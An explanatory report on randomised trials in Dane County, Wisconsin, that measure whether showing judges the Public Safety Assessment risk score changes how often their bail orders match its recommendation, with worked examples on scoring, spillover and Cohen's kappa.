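# Does showing judges an algorithmic risk score change their agreement with it? Evidence from randomised pretrial experiments

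## The bail decision and the risk score

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be arrested again if a judge releases them before trial. Many American judges now see one when they set bail. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group, estimated that in 2017 about 20 percent of Americans lived somewhere with a scientifically validated tool of this kind (cited by the reporter Hamer, 2019).

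In the best-documented trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges agreed with the score slightly more often when they saw it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, put the rise at about 5.6 percentage points. Agreement here means only that the judge's order matches the recommendation that comes with the score, whether or not the judge saw it. When shown the recommendation, the judge still went against it in 232 of 948 cases, or about a quarter (own arithmetic from the published counts).

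### A first appearance in Dane County

A judge makes the bail decision at the "first appearance", the first time that someone still in custody after an arrest goes before a judge. In Dane County, a court commissioner runs these hearings and then passes the case to a circuit judge. Below, "judge" means either one. People who only receive a citation from the police, or who pay the standard bail for a misdemeanor, do not come to this hearing in custody.

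For *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) observed several court sessions, some from a seat next to the commissioner. On weekday afternoons, the commissioner usually heard the cases of 20 to 40 arrestees in 90 to 150 minutes, in a secure courtroom attached to the jail. Each hearing took three to seven minutes. An assistant district attorney spoke for the prosecution, and a public defender spoke for almost every arrestee. Arrestees attended in person but usually said nothing to the court.

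The commissioner could use a desktop computer to read the charges and a sworn police affidavit and to look up state court records. The prosecutor talked about the charges, the incident and the person's record. The defender talked about whichever of those helped, and about the person's family, work and years in the county, which an assistant had usually asked about in the jail that morning. If the prosecutor agreed to release without money bail, the commissioner ordinarily ordered it, so a risk score presumably made little difference in those cases.

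The commissioner chose between two kinds of order. A signature bond releases the person on a signed promise to return. It names a sum that the county may claim if the person breaks the terms, though Greiner and colleagues found that the county rarely did so. Cash bail releases the person only once somebody deposits a set sum with the court, and Wisconsin has no commercial bail bondsmen to put up the money. The commissioner could also add conditions such as monitoring, drug testing or an order to stay away from someone. Wisconsin law also allows a person to be held without bail, but the procedure was so burdensome that the researchers had no record of anyone trying it. A commissioner who wanted something other than near-automatic release therefore set cash bail, knowing that a high figure might well keep the person in jail until the case ended.

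The type of bail a judge orders does not alone determine whether someone leaves jail. Some people given cash bail pay it and are released. Some people given a signature bond stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them, or because the new arrest broke the terms of their probation. An experiment that measures agreement therefore counts judges' orders, not the number of people who leave jail.

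*Cash Bail in Dane County* (McNamara, Esqueda and Clark-Bernhardt, 2022) describes the Wisconsin rules as they stood just after the randomised trial. The judge was to consider first how likely the defendant was to appear for trial, then the gravity of the charges, the possible penalty, the person's record, their ability to pay, whether they were already on bail or probation, and whether they had fled or broken conditions before. Any bail could be only as much as was necessary to get the person back to court. The judge could impose other conditions to protect the public, but couldn't ask for more money for that purpose. The legislature has since loosened the limit on bail. The current text, in the Wisconsin Legislature's *Considerations in setting conditions of release*, includes a second ground for bail, under which the only limit on the amount is that it not be excessive.

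### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The risk score in the Dane County trial was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy then called the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, funded its development, which ended in 2013. The developers wanted a score that would work anywhere in the United States and require no interview with the arrestee. They drew on more than 1.5 million cases from over 300 jurisdictions, according to The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017).

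The PSA covers three things that might go wrong after release, and Greiner and colleagues defined each of them for the period between the first appearance and the end of the case:

- **Failure to appear (FTA):** an unexcused absence from a scheduled hearing, after which the court issues a warrant.
- **New criminal activity (NCA):** a new booking, arrest or citation with at least one charge that could carry jail time.
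- **New violent criminal activity (NVCA):** the same, where state law classes a charge as violent. Every NVCA is also an NCA.

The second and third record arrests, whether or not they led to a conviction, so "criminal activity" is a loose name for them. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*, the tool's official guide, now uses the plainer phrase "new criminal arrest".

The risk scores use nine factors. Age is the only demographic factor, so the scores do not use race or gender. The other eight are whether the current offense is violent, whether another charge was pending at the arrest, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed hearings in the past two years, missed hearings before that, and any past sentence to incarceration. The number of points for each factor depends on the outcome being predicted. For example, a pending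 charge adds one point to the score for failure to appear (FTA) and three to the score for new criminal activity (NCA), while a hearing missed more than two years ago counts only toward FTA.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) gives the full table of weights and the conversion to final scores. Points for failure to appear (FTA) run from 0 to 7, and points for new criminal activity (NCA) run from 0 to 13. A fixed rule converts each total to a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 6 (highest). Violence has a yes-or-no flag instead, which is set at four points or more.

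A hypothetical 27-year-old man is under arrest for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one old misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date last year. He has never served a sentence.

| Fact about him | FTA points | NCA points | Violence flag points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 27 | not used | 0 | not used |
| Current offense not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
| One pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
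| One misdemeanor conviction, no felony | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No violent conviction | not used | 0 | 0 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| No older missed hearing | 0 | not used | not used |
| No past sentence to incarceration | not used | 0 | not used |
| **Total** | **4** | **5** | **2** |
| **Result** | **score 4** | **score 4** | **no flag** |

(A real court couldn't do it this way: Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and requires an automated system.)

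The Decision-Making Framework, or DMF, converts the two scores and the flag into a recommendation. It is a local rule that reflects a county's policies, laws and resources, so it can differ between jurisdictions, although the PSA's scoring is the same everywhere. Dane County's DMF automatically recommended cash bail if the person had a violence flag, was charged with one of several serious violent offenses, or had been extradited by another jurisdiction. For everyone else, in the simplified version that Ben-Michael and colleagues give, it recommended a signature bond if the FTA and NCA scores were both below 5, and cash bail otherwise.

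The invented man has a 4 on both scores, so he narrowly gets a recommendation of a signature bond. Any one of three changes would turn it into cash bail. If he had also missed a hearing ten years ago, he would have one more FTA point, raising his total from 4 to 5 and his FTA score from 4 to 5. If he were 22 instead of 27, his NCA points would rise from 5 to 7 and his NCA score would become 5. If his age and record stayed the same but the arrest were for a violent offense, he would have four points toward the flag, enough for an automatic recommendation of cash bail. Because the recommendation has only two values, it doesn't show how close he is to cash bail. He gets the same recommendation as somebody with no record, but a judge who reads the underlying scores has good reason to treat the two differently.

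The full DMF split cash bail into three bands (up to $500, $501 to $2,500, and more than $2,500) and could also recommend a level of supervision. The studies of agreement mostly reduce this to a choice between signature bond and cash bail. From here on, "recommendation" means one of those two options.

The recommendation also fit poorly with the law of the time. An NCA score of 5 was enough by itself to produce a recommendation of cash bail, but judges were supposed to set the amount only to bring the person back to court. Greiner and colleagues report that, in practice, the choice between cash and signature depended mainly on the risk that the person would miss the next hearing. A commissioner who disagreed with a recommendation based on the NCA score alone may therefore have been following the statute.

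### Why agreement is worth measuring

The recommendation binds nobody. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe a judge free to accept it, modify it or ignore it. However good or bad the PSA is at prediction, then, it can affect who goes home only by way of the judge. (Supervision is a partial exception. When the commissioner had the printout and named no level of supervision, the county's pretrial office simply applied the one in the DMF.)

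Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that even accurate recommendations may not improve decisions if judges selectively ignore them. Public defenders in Dane County had the opposite concern before the trial began. According to The Practice, they feared that an algorithm was taking over from judges, and the researchers had to reassure them that judges could disregard it. The agreement rate is relevant to both concerns. If it doesn't change at all when judges see the recommendation, they are probably getting little from it, while a jump to nearly 100 percent would support the defenders' concern.

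A single case can't show whether the score changed a decision. Hamer described a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanor cases and one missed court date. His scores were 4 for FTA and 3 for NCA, with no flag, and the recommendation was a signature bond. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, according to the fuller version in Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*. The commissioner, Brian Asmus, called it a close call and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." The PSA may have influenced him, but most arrestees in the county got signature bonds before it was introduced (72 percent between 2012 and 2016, by a county count that Greiner and colleagues cite), and nobody can know what he would have ordered without it.

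### Random assignment and the luck of the draw

Comparing judges' decisions before and after Dane County adopted the PSA wouldn't help much either. At the same time, the county sped up hearings, began sending text-message reminders of court dates and ended blanket drug testing, so any change in the decisions might have come from one of those.

Random assignment avoids this problem. In each case, something like a coin flip decides whether the judge receives the printout. Because a coin flip has no connection with anyone's record, charge, lawyer or manner in court, with enough cases the two groups end up alike in all of these, and in things nobody recorded. Staff can work out the recommendation even when the judge doesn't see it, so researchers can measure agreement in both groups. If judges match the recommendation more often when they receive the printout, the printout is the likely reason.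 Dane County used the last digit of the case number instead of a coin flip.

Random assignment makes the two groups similar, but not identical. Suppose the printout made no difference, and a judge matched the recommendation 70 percent of the time with or without it. If 1,800 of that judge's cases were divided at random into two groups of 900, one group would happen to contain a few more of the cases in which the judge disagrees with the recommendation, so the two agreement rates would differ a little by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance difference. In this invented example it is about 2.2 percentage points. With 100 cases in each group it would be about 6.5, and a gap of 5 points would be little evidence that the printout had an effect.

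A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to about two above it. If a trial finds a shift of 4 points with a standard error of 1.5, the interval runs from about 1 to 7. With a standard error of 3, it runs from about −2 to 10. That range includes zero, so researchers can't rule out that the printout had no effect, but they can't rule out a shift of 9 points either. The "95%" describes the method. If researchers repeated the same trial many times, randomising afresh each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true shift.

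The interval accounts only for chance in the random assignment of cases. The estimate could be off by more than the interval indicates if staff gave the judge printouts in the wrong cases, or if the judge learned from cases where the score was shown to guess it in cases where it was withheld.

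## How the score is shown in some cases and withheld in others

The Dane County trial needed an almost instant way to assign cases. Until moments before a session, court staff often didn't know which arrestees would appear, because some paid bail first and others were still waiting for charges or a police affidavit. A mix-up in the courtroom could also have kept someone in jail for longer. To avoid adding a step on the day, Greiner and colleagues used the court's own case numbers.

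### From case number to printout

A clerk gave each case the next number in sequence as it entered the system, and the judge received the printout only if the last digit was even. According to Imai and colleagues, only this clerk knew which numbers were coming up, so a prosecutor couldn't time a charge to get an odd or an even number. When a hearing covered several case numbers, the smallest one determined whether the judge received the printout.

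Two county employees, the "assessors", prepared the scores. Each morning they took the jail's list of new arrestees and looked up every eligible person in Wisconsin's court records, the FBI's national crime database and public databases from other places. They typed what they found into a program that computed the PSA scores and the recommendation. They completed 15 to 30 assessments on an average day. They did assessments for both odd and even numbers, but the program blocked them from printing the result for an odd number.

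When the number was even, the assessors printed at least four copies of the score and gave one each to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defender. The lawyers usually got theirs only minutes before the session began. The commissioner often asked them to frame their arguments around the printout, or to explain why they wanted something different. He normally mentioned the printout when he announced his decision, and if he forgot, an assessor often brought it up.

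The lawyers' arguments, as well as the information the judge saw, could therefore differ between the two groups of cases. The trial measures the combined effect of the scores, the criminal history on the same printout, and any change in the lawyers' arguments when the printout was shown.

The court clerk usually read out the case number at the start of each hearing, so anyone in the room could notice if an even-numbered case had no printout. Staff could then take another case first while an assessor found or produced the missing printout. Greiner and colleagues are confident that the right cases got printouts, with at most a handful of exceptions.

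In the first year's data, the two groups were similar, as expected under random assignment. Each had 1,131 cases. The shown group included 496 Black arrestees and 242 women, and the withheld group included 507 Black arrestees and 236 women. The average ages were 33.8 in the shown group and 33.6 in the withheld group. A felony was the most serious charge in about 70 percent of cases in both groups.

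The recommendations were similar in the two groups, which is the similarity that matters most for measuring agreement. Ben-Michael and colleagues give counts for a slightly smaller set of cases, in which the recommendation was cash bail in 35.3 percent of the shown group and 36.5 percent of the withheld group (own arithmetic). Judges may agree more readily with one kind of recommendation than the other, so a large gap between these percentages could by itself have produced a difference in agreement.

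### Thirty months, mostly one judge

The county introduced the PSA in April 2017 and used that month as a trial run. Randomisation began about a month later. Greiner and colleagues date the official start to May, and the reporting period in the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2018) begins on 26 May. But the research organisation MDRC (2023) gives June, as does Clark-Bernhardt, the county's manager of policy and practice innovation, in the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019).

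The trial was originally planned to last two years. Records from 2014 and 2015 had suggested that 3,000 to 3,400 cases a year would reach these hearings, but only about 2,200 eligible cases did in the first year, so the county agreed to another six months. Randomisation ended in December 2019. From 3 January 2020, according to Clark-Bernhardt, staff were to print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody.

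The researchers planned to track missed court dates, new arrests and days in jail for two years after each hearing. Agreement can be measured on the day of the hearing, when the judge issues the order. But the researchers received the data in stages, and the published figures on agreement come from an interim dataset covering the first 12 of the 30 months. Greiner and colleagues left out about 240 cases because the court database did not record how they ended, which left 2,262. Imai and colleagues, and later Ben-Michael and colleagues, kept only each person's first hearing in the study. This reduced the dataset to 1,891 cases, with 948 in the shown group and 943 in the withheld group.

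If cases kept arriving at the first year's pace, the whole trial enrolled roughly 5,700 to 6,300 cases (my arithmetic, excluding and including the 240). *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, January 2024) summarises the final report on the trial.

The number of judges is much smaller. Greiner and colleagues write that Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings. At least one other person presided at times, since PBS Wisconsin reported on the hearing in which Brian Asmus went along with the PSA. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* also uses the plural "Commissioners". In the shown cases, circuit judges who later reviewed someone's bail could consult the printout, though few did. The agreement figures cover only the first order.

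So this is close to a study of one commissioner's decisions, Hanson's. The standard error of the agreement shift, about 2 percentage points, doesn't include how much the result could vary between commissioners, and adding more of Hanson's cases wouldn't change that.

### Why the withheld cases need a score too

Each case has two possible decisions: the one the judge would make with the printout, D(1), and the one the judge would make without it, D(0). Only one of them ever happens. If A stands for the recommendation, the agreement shift is the difference between two probabilities:

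P(D(1) = A) − P(D(0) = A)

The shown group provides an estimate of the first probability, and the withheld group an estimate of the second. The second estimate is possible only because the assessors also scored the odd-numbered cases.

Without those scores, researchers could still have compared how often judges ordered cash bail in the two groups. In Dane County, they would have found almost no difference, since judges ordered a signature bond in 705 of the 948 shown cases and 705 of the 943 withheld cases, or 74.4 and 74.8 percent (own arithmetic). But agreement can rise while the overall rate barely changes if the printout makes judges stricter with some people and more lenient with others.

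Researchers also cannot measure the printout's effect from the shown cases alone, because judges would match many recommendations without seeing them. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 recommendations, follows 750 and overrides 250. If the same judge matches 70 percent of recommendations in a withheld group, then about 700 of the 1,000 decisions would have matched anyway, and showing the printout accounts for a net increase of about 50.

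Comparing what happened to people afterwards doesn't measure the effect of showing the score either. If the 250 people in the overridden cases turned up for court more reliably than the other 750, the printout couldn't explain the difference, because the judge had one in all 1,000 cases. The judge may have overridden the recommendation because a defender described a steady job or the police affidavit described a trivial incident, and such facts could also explain why these people came back.

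### What the agreement shift takes for granted

The estimate rests on two assumptions. One is random assignment, which means that whether the judge gets the printout must be unrelated to the recommendation and to either of the two decisions the judge might make. The case-number rule gives good reason to believe this.

The other assumption is that there is no spillover, meaning that the decision in one case doesn't depend on whether the judge had printouts in other cases. The notation above already assumes this, since it gives each case only two possible decisions, D(1) and D(0), depending on whether the judge had the printout in that case. If printouts in other cases matter too, each case has a possible decision for every pattern of printouts across the trial, and with 1,891 cases there are 2 to the power of 1,891 such patterns. A comparison of two groups can't distinguish between their effects.

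Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume a "single-blinded" design, in which the arrestee doesn't know whether the judge received the recommendation. They need this to study what people do after the hearing. They require that showing the judge the printout affect the person's later behaviour only through the judge's decision. Formally, Y(0, d) = Y(1, d), where Y(z, d) is the person's later behaviour when the printout has status z (0 if withheld, 1 if shown) and the judge's decision is d.

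Measuring the shift in agreement doesn't require this assumption, because the judge's order comes before any missed hearing or new arrest. This matters in Dane County, where the arrestees were hardly blind. Clark-Bernhardt writes that they were told in custody that they were part of a study, and at the hearing that followed, the commissioner usually mentioned the printout if there was one.

Imai and colleagues argue that an arrestee wouldn't care whether the judge had seen the PSA, and might not even know. The first argument is stronger, because an arrestee's knowing would affect the analysis only if it changed their behaviour, and it's hard to see why it would change it much.

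A bigger worry is that the pretrial office set supervision differently in the two groups. By default, it used the DMF's supervision level in the shown cases and its own judgement in the withheld ones. Two people with the same signature bond could therefore leave jail under different supervision, which could affect whether they came back to court. Any study of later outcomes in this trial has to account for this difference, but it doesn't affect the shift in agreement.

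### Randomising cases, judges or invented cases

Randomising cases, as Dane County did, lets researchers compare the same judge's decisions with and without the score. Hanson's habits, his mood in winter and his view of drug charges affect both groups about equally. A county with one commissioner can run such a trial, and a year of ordinary hearings provides enough cases to detect a shift of a few points. The drawback is that the same judge switches between having the printout and not having it several times in an afternoon.

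Greiner and colleagues also considered assigning people instead of cases, so that someone arrested three times would always be in the same group. They decided against this for Dane County because the PSA's developers had treated each hearing separately in their data, and because it was easier to define what happened "before the case ends" for one case than for a person with several. The visible case number also let everyone in court help enforce the rule.

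The researchers acknowledged that one person could have two open cases at once, one in each group, and that a commissioner who remembered the person's record might guess what the withheld printout contained. For other jurisdictions, where software would assign cases, they recommended basing the assignment on the arrestee's identification number.

Randomising judges would mean some always get the printout and others never do, so the second group couldn't learn from it. This would not have worked in Dane County, because nearly all the cases would have fallen into whichever group Hanson was in. Larger courthouses have a similar problem.

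Suppose an experiment randomly chooses four of its eight judges to receive printouts of the score. Even without printouts, the judges' rates of agreement with the score would differ, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The difference between the two groups' average rates then has a standard error of about 5.7 points (8 × √(1/4 + 1/4)), even if every judge hears thousands of cases. A true shift of 5.6 points could not be distinguished from the luck of drawing four agreeable judges. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would require 64 judges.

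Researchers can improve on this by comparing each judge with that judge's own record from before the trial. But judges can still talk to each other, and lawyers can still carry an argument from one courtroom to the next. An experiment with bail guidelines in Philadelphia randomised judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that designs which tie each treatment group to a particular decision-maker have some precedent in healthcare but are still uncommon in research on people working with algorithms.

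In experiments with hypothetical cases, researchers describe an arrest to many judges, show the score to a random half of them, and ask them all what they would order. Every judge responds to the same facts, so differences between cases don't affect the comparison. Researchers can include judges from many places, and can attach a high score to a record that would normally get a low one, which no court could do to a real defendant. Judges who read only one case, however, have no time to learn the tool.

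Experiments that use hypothetical cases leave out most of a real hearing. No defendant goes to jail if the judge is too strict or misses court if the judge is too lenient, and no prosecutor has to explain why the state wants stricter terms than the score suggests. A judge who notices the score may also guess what the researchers are testing. Imai and colleagues write that before their own trial, studies of how risk scores affect judges' decisions had relied on hypothetical cases or on court records without random assignment.

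Randomising real cases seems the best of these options for measuring how much a printout influences a working judge's decisions, provided that spillover is small.

### When the judge can guess the missing score

The score may not have been fully withheld. Hanson told Greiner and colleagues that as he became more familiar with the PSA, he thought he got better at partly guessing what it would have shown in cases where he had no printout.

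This is easy to believe, because the PSA is a short list of factors with fixed points, and he could look up many of the facts on the computer in front of him. He had also seen printouts for about a month before randomisation began, so he already knew something about the tool by the first withheld case. But he recognised that he usually couldn't be sure of his guesses, because the assessors had more time and more information.

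The lawyers could also have learned how the score works. A prosecutor who had read a few hundred printouts would know how much a pending charge counts towards the score, and could emphasise that charge in a case where nobody had the score. Greiner and colleagues don't report this happening, but nothing in the design would have prevented it.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a judge's orders would match the PSA's recommendation in 68 percent of cases in a courthouse that has never used the PSA, and in 76 percent of cases when the judge has the printout. The printout then raises agreement by 8 percentage points. If the judge has learned to work out the recommendation in some of the withheld cases, and responds as if the printout were there, agreement in the withheld cases rises too, and the estimated effect is smaller than 8 points.

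| Withheld cases in which the judge works out the recommendation | Agreement in shown group | Agreement in withheld group | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 68% | 8 points |
| One quarter | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Half | 76% | 72% | 4 points |
| All | 76% | 76% | 0 points |

The measured shift equals the true shift multiplied by the share of withheld cases in which the judge can't work out the recommendation. In the last row, the PSA changes decisions equally in both groups, so a researcher comparing them would conclude that it has no effect. If Hanson had guessed correctly in a quarter of the withheld cases and acted on those guesses, the 5.6 points measured in Dane County would imply a true effect of about 7.5 points (own arithmetic). This is only an illustration, because he did not quantify his guessing.

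The 8 points in the example are the relevant figure for a county that has never used the PSA and is considering adopting it. The smaller figure is closer to what a county needs if its judges already know the tool and it is deciding whether to keep printing the sheet for each hearing.

Spillover can also inflate the measured shift, so the shift can't be treated as a minimum. A judge who has come to rely on the printout may feel exposed without one, and might order cash bail for people he would once have released on a signature. If the withheld recommendations were for signature bonds, agreement in the withheld group would fall below 68 percent, and the gap between the groups would overstate the PSA's effect.

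*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* argues that most earlier studies treat a judge's readiness to follow an algorithm as a fixed trait, when it may depend on how the experiment is set up. A commissioner who gets the printout in half of his cases may read it differently from one who gets it in every case, as the county intended from January 2020.

### Looking for spillover in the data

Restricting the data to each person's first hearing in the study deals with the most obvious kind of spillover. If a man came before Hanson with a printout in August and without one in October, Hanson might remember the scores. Keeping only first hearings removes that problem but drops 371 of the 2,262 cases, or 16 percent (own arithmetic). It doesn't remove the effect of what Hanson learned from other people's printouts. A person's first hearing in the study also may not follow their first arrest, so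 Hanson may have known them for years or seen their printout in the trial month of April 2017.

In an appendix, Imai and colleagues test for spillover between different people's cases. The judge decided the 1,891 cases on 274 different dates. The researchers didn't know the order of the cases within a day, so they asked whether a decision was related to the share of cases with printouts on the previous hearing date. The steps were as follows:

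1. Number the hearing dates in order, and use only the decisions made on even-numbered dates.
2. Measure how strongly the severity of those decisions (signature bond, smaller cash bail or larger cash bail) goes together with the share of printouts on the date before, after allowing for whether the case itself had a printout.
3. Leave the even-numbered dates alone, but flip a simulated coin for every case on the odd-numbered dates to decide afresh whether it "had" a printout. Measure the relationship again.
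4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the simulated relationship is at least as strong as the real one.

If the previous date's printouts influenced the judge, the real relationship should be stronger than most of the simulated ones. Instead, about 71 percent of the simulations produced a relationship at least as strong as the real one (p = 0.71). Imai and colleagues take this as consistent with no spillover, but they warn that the test could have missed any effect that wasn't fairly large.

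The researchers simulated data with spillover of various sizes and ran the test on each to estimate how large the spillover had to be for the test to detect it. The test detected it about 80 percent of the time only when going from no printouts on the previous date to printouts in every case multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7. Judges ordered cash bail in about 25 percent of these cases, and multiplying those odds by 2.7 gives about 48 percent (own arithmetic). So the previous session's printouts would have had to nearly double the use of cash bail for the test to detect the effect reliably. One reason is that there were only about seven of these cases per date, roughly half of them with printouts, so dates on which all or none had one must have been rare, leaving little variation between dates for the test to use.

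Even a much larger dataset wouldn't be enough, because the test measures average severity rather than agreement with the recommendation. Giving judges the printout for the case they were deciding barely changed the overall share of signature bonds, because stricter and more lenient decisions roughly balanced. Printouts from the day before could push decisions toward the recommendation in the same balanced way, and the test would probably miss this.

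The test also compares one hearing date with the next, but Hanson described a skill that grew over months. By the winter of 2017 he would have seen hundreds of printouts, so it would hardly matter whether three or five of the previous day's cases had one. The test is good for detecting a mood that carries over from one session to the next, but the main spillover concern for the trial was this gradual learning.

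Comparing the early months with the later ones would better test whether Hanson was learning to do without the printout. If he was, the agreement shift should shrink as the trial goes on. But the shift's standard error is 2 points for the whole first year, about 2.8 for each half of it, and about 4 for the difference between the halves, so the shift would have to fall by about 8 points before the decline stood out clearly from chance. With all 30 months, a fall of about 5 points would be enough (own arithmetic, assuming a steady flow of cases). Even then, the comparison would miss anything he had already learned in April 2017, before the first withheld case.

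## What agreement with a score means and how it is measured

In each case, the judge's decision either matches the recommendation or doesn't. Let D be the decision and A the recommendation, each equal to 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond. The agreement indicator for case i is:

Mᵢ = 1 if Dᵢ = Aᵢ, and Mᵢ = 0 otherwise

A group's agreement rate is the average of M over its cases. The agreement shift is the agreement rate in the shown group minus the rate in the withheld group, which is how Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate it.

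A hypothetical judge has 100 cases in each group. In both groups, the recommendation is a signature bond in 60 cases and cash bail in 40.

| Recommendation | Judge's order | Withheld group | Shown group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond (60 cases) | Signature bond | 48 | 52 |
| Signature bond (60 cases) | Cash bail | 12 | 8 |
| Cash bail (40 cases) | Signature bond | 24 | 20 |
| Cash bail (40 cases) | Cash bail | 16 | 20 |
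| **All 100 cases** | **Matches the recommendation** | **64** | **72** |
| **All 100 cases** | **Cash bail** | **28** | **28** |

The agreement rate is 64 percent without the printout and 72 percent with it, so the shift is 8 percentage points.

### Agreement is not influence, deference or accuracy

The judge matched 64 recommendations in the withheld group without seeing any of them. Some agreement is to be expected, since a judge who worries about pending charges and missed hearings is considering much the same facts that go into the PSA. Pretrial agencies use a similar measure, the "concurrence rate", which is the share of defendants whose supervision or detention fits their assessed risk. A high concurrence rate doesn't show that the score changed any decisions.

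The printout influences a decision if the judge would have decided differently without it, that is, if D(1) ≠ D(0). Researchers can't observe both decisions in a real case, but they can get closer in a laboratory by asking people for a prediction before and after showing them the algorithm's advice. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after receiving algorithmic advice. That figure measures influence directly, though people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

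A score can also influence decisions without changing the agreement rate. Suppose the printout had made the invented judge more lenient with everyone, so that cash bail orders fell from 12 to 6 where the recommendation was a signature bond, and from 16 to 10 where it was cash bail. Twelve fewer people in every hundred would get cash bail, which is a large effect. But the judge would still match 64 recommendations, 54 for a signature bond and 10 for cash bail, so the agreement shift would be zero.

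Deference is narrower than influence. A judge defers when they adopt the recommendation because it is the recommendation, whatever they think of the case themselves. Another judge might set cash bail because the printout shows a missed hearing that nobody had mentioned, which is influence but not deference. If the recommendation was also cash bail, M equals 1 for both judges. Even a judge who says he is following the PSA, as Commissioner Asmus did, may only be citing it to support an order he already preferred.

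Accuracy depends on what the arrested person would do after release, which M doesn't take into account. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that researchers call agreement "validity" when they compare a rater with a gold standard, and "reliability" when they compare one rater with another. The PSA's recommendation is not a gold standard, because it combines a prediction with a county's policy about how much risk to accept, and either could be wrong. If the four extra people who got cash bail in the invented shown group would all have come back to court on a signature bond, the judge would have made worse decisions while agreeing with the recommendation more often.

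### Stricter in some cases, more lenient in others

The invented judge orders cash bail in 28 cases in each group, so the average decision is the same. But with the printout, the judge orders cash bail four more times when the recommendation is cash bail and four fewer times when it is a signature bond. Both changes raise agreement, but they cancel out in the total number of cash bail orders.

To write this as a formula, let p be the share of cases in which the recommendation is cash bail. Let Δ₁ be the change in the judge's cash bail rate among those cases when the printout is shown, and Δ₀ the change among cases where the recommendation is a signature bond. Then:

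Agreement shift = p × Δ₁ − (1 − p) × Δ₀

The minus sign is needed because ordering more cash bail when the recommendation is a signature bond lowers agreement. In the example, Δ₁ is 20/40 − 16/40, or 10 points, and Δ₀ is 8/60 − 12/60, or about −6.7 points. Stricter decisions therefore add 0.4 × 10 = 4 points to agreement, and more lenient ones add 0.6 × 6.7 ≈ 4 points.

The change in the overall cash bail rate has the same two ingredients, with a plus sign:

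Change in cash bail rate = p × Δ₁ + (1 − p) × Δ₀

A reader can therefore calculate both parts from just the agreement shift S and the change in the cash bail rate C. The stricter decisions contribute (S + C)/2, and the more lenient ones contribute (S − C)/2. With S = 8 and C = 0, each part is 4. For the judge who became more lenient with everyone, S = 0 and C = −12, so the parts are −6 and +6, which means the judge moved away from recommendations of cash bail as much as towards recommendations of a signature bond.

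These formulas assume that p is the same in both groups, but random assignment makes it only roughly the same. Averaged over the two groups, the invented judge matches about 83 percent of signature bond recommendations and 45 percent of cash bail recommendations. If the shown group happened to have one percentage point fewer cash bail recommendations, its agreement rate would be about 0.4 percentage points higher for that reason alone.

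### Agreement by chance, and Cohen's kappa

Two people who decide independently will still agree some of the time. Suppose the invented judge chose by lottery which 28 of the 100 people would get cash bail. On average, 40 percent of those 28 orders, or 11.2, would go to people recommended for cash bail. Of the 72 signature bonds, 60 percent, or 43.2, would go to people recommended for a signature bond. The judge's decisions would therefore match about 54 of the 100 recommendations.

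Cohen's kappa, the most common statistic for agreement between two raters, adjusts for this. Its formula is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) quotes Cohen's description of kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

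Kappa is (0.64 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544), or 0.21, for the withheld group and (0.72 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544), or 0.39, for the shown group. The judge's agreement with the score was about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement without the printout, and almost two fifths of the way with it.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if one decision dominates. If nearly all the charges in the invented cases were minor, the recommendation might be a signature bond in 94 of 100 cases, and the judge might also order one in 94, with cash bail both recommended and ordered for only one person. The judge would then match 90 recommendations (89 signature bonds and 1 cash bail). Chance alone would produce 88.7 matches, so kappa would be only 0.11. That is lower than the 0.21 for the original withheld group, where the judge matched 64.

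Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* says it can arise because one outcome really is very common or because one evaluator tends to choose that outcome whatever the case. Both can occur in bail decisions, because many arrestees have short records and some judges order signature bonds for almost everyone.

The low kappa reflects something real. A judge who ordered a signature bond every time, without looking at anyone's record, would match 94 recommendations, so matching 90 isn't much evidence that the judge assesses risk as the PSA does. But the 0.11 alone doesn't show that the judge and the recommendation differed in only 10 cases, so a researcher who reports kappa should also give the raw agreement rate.

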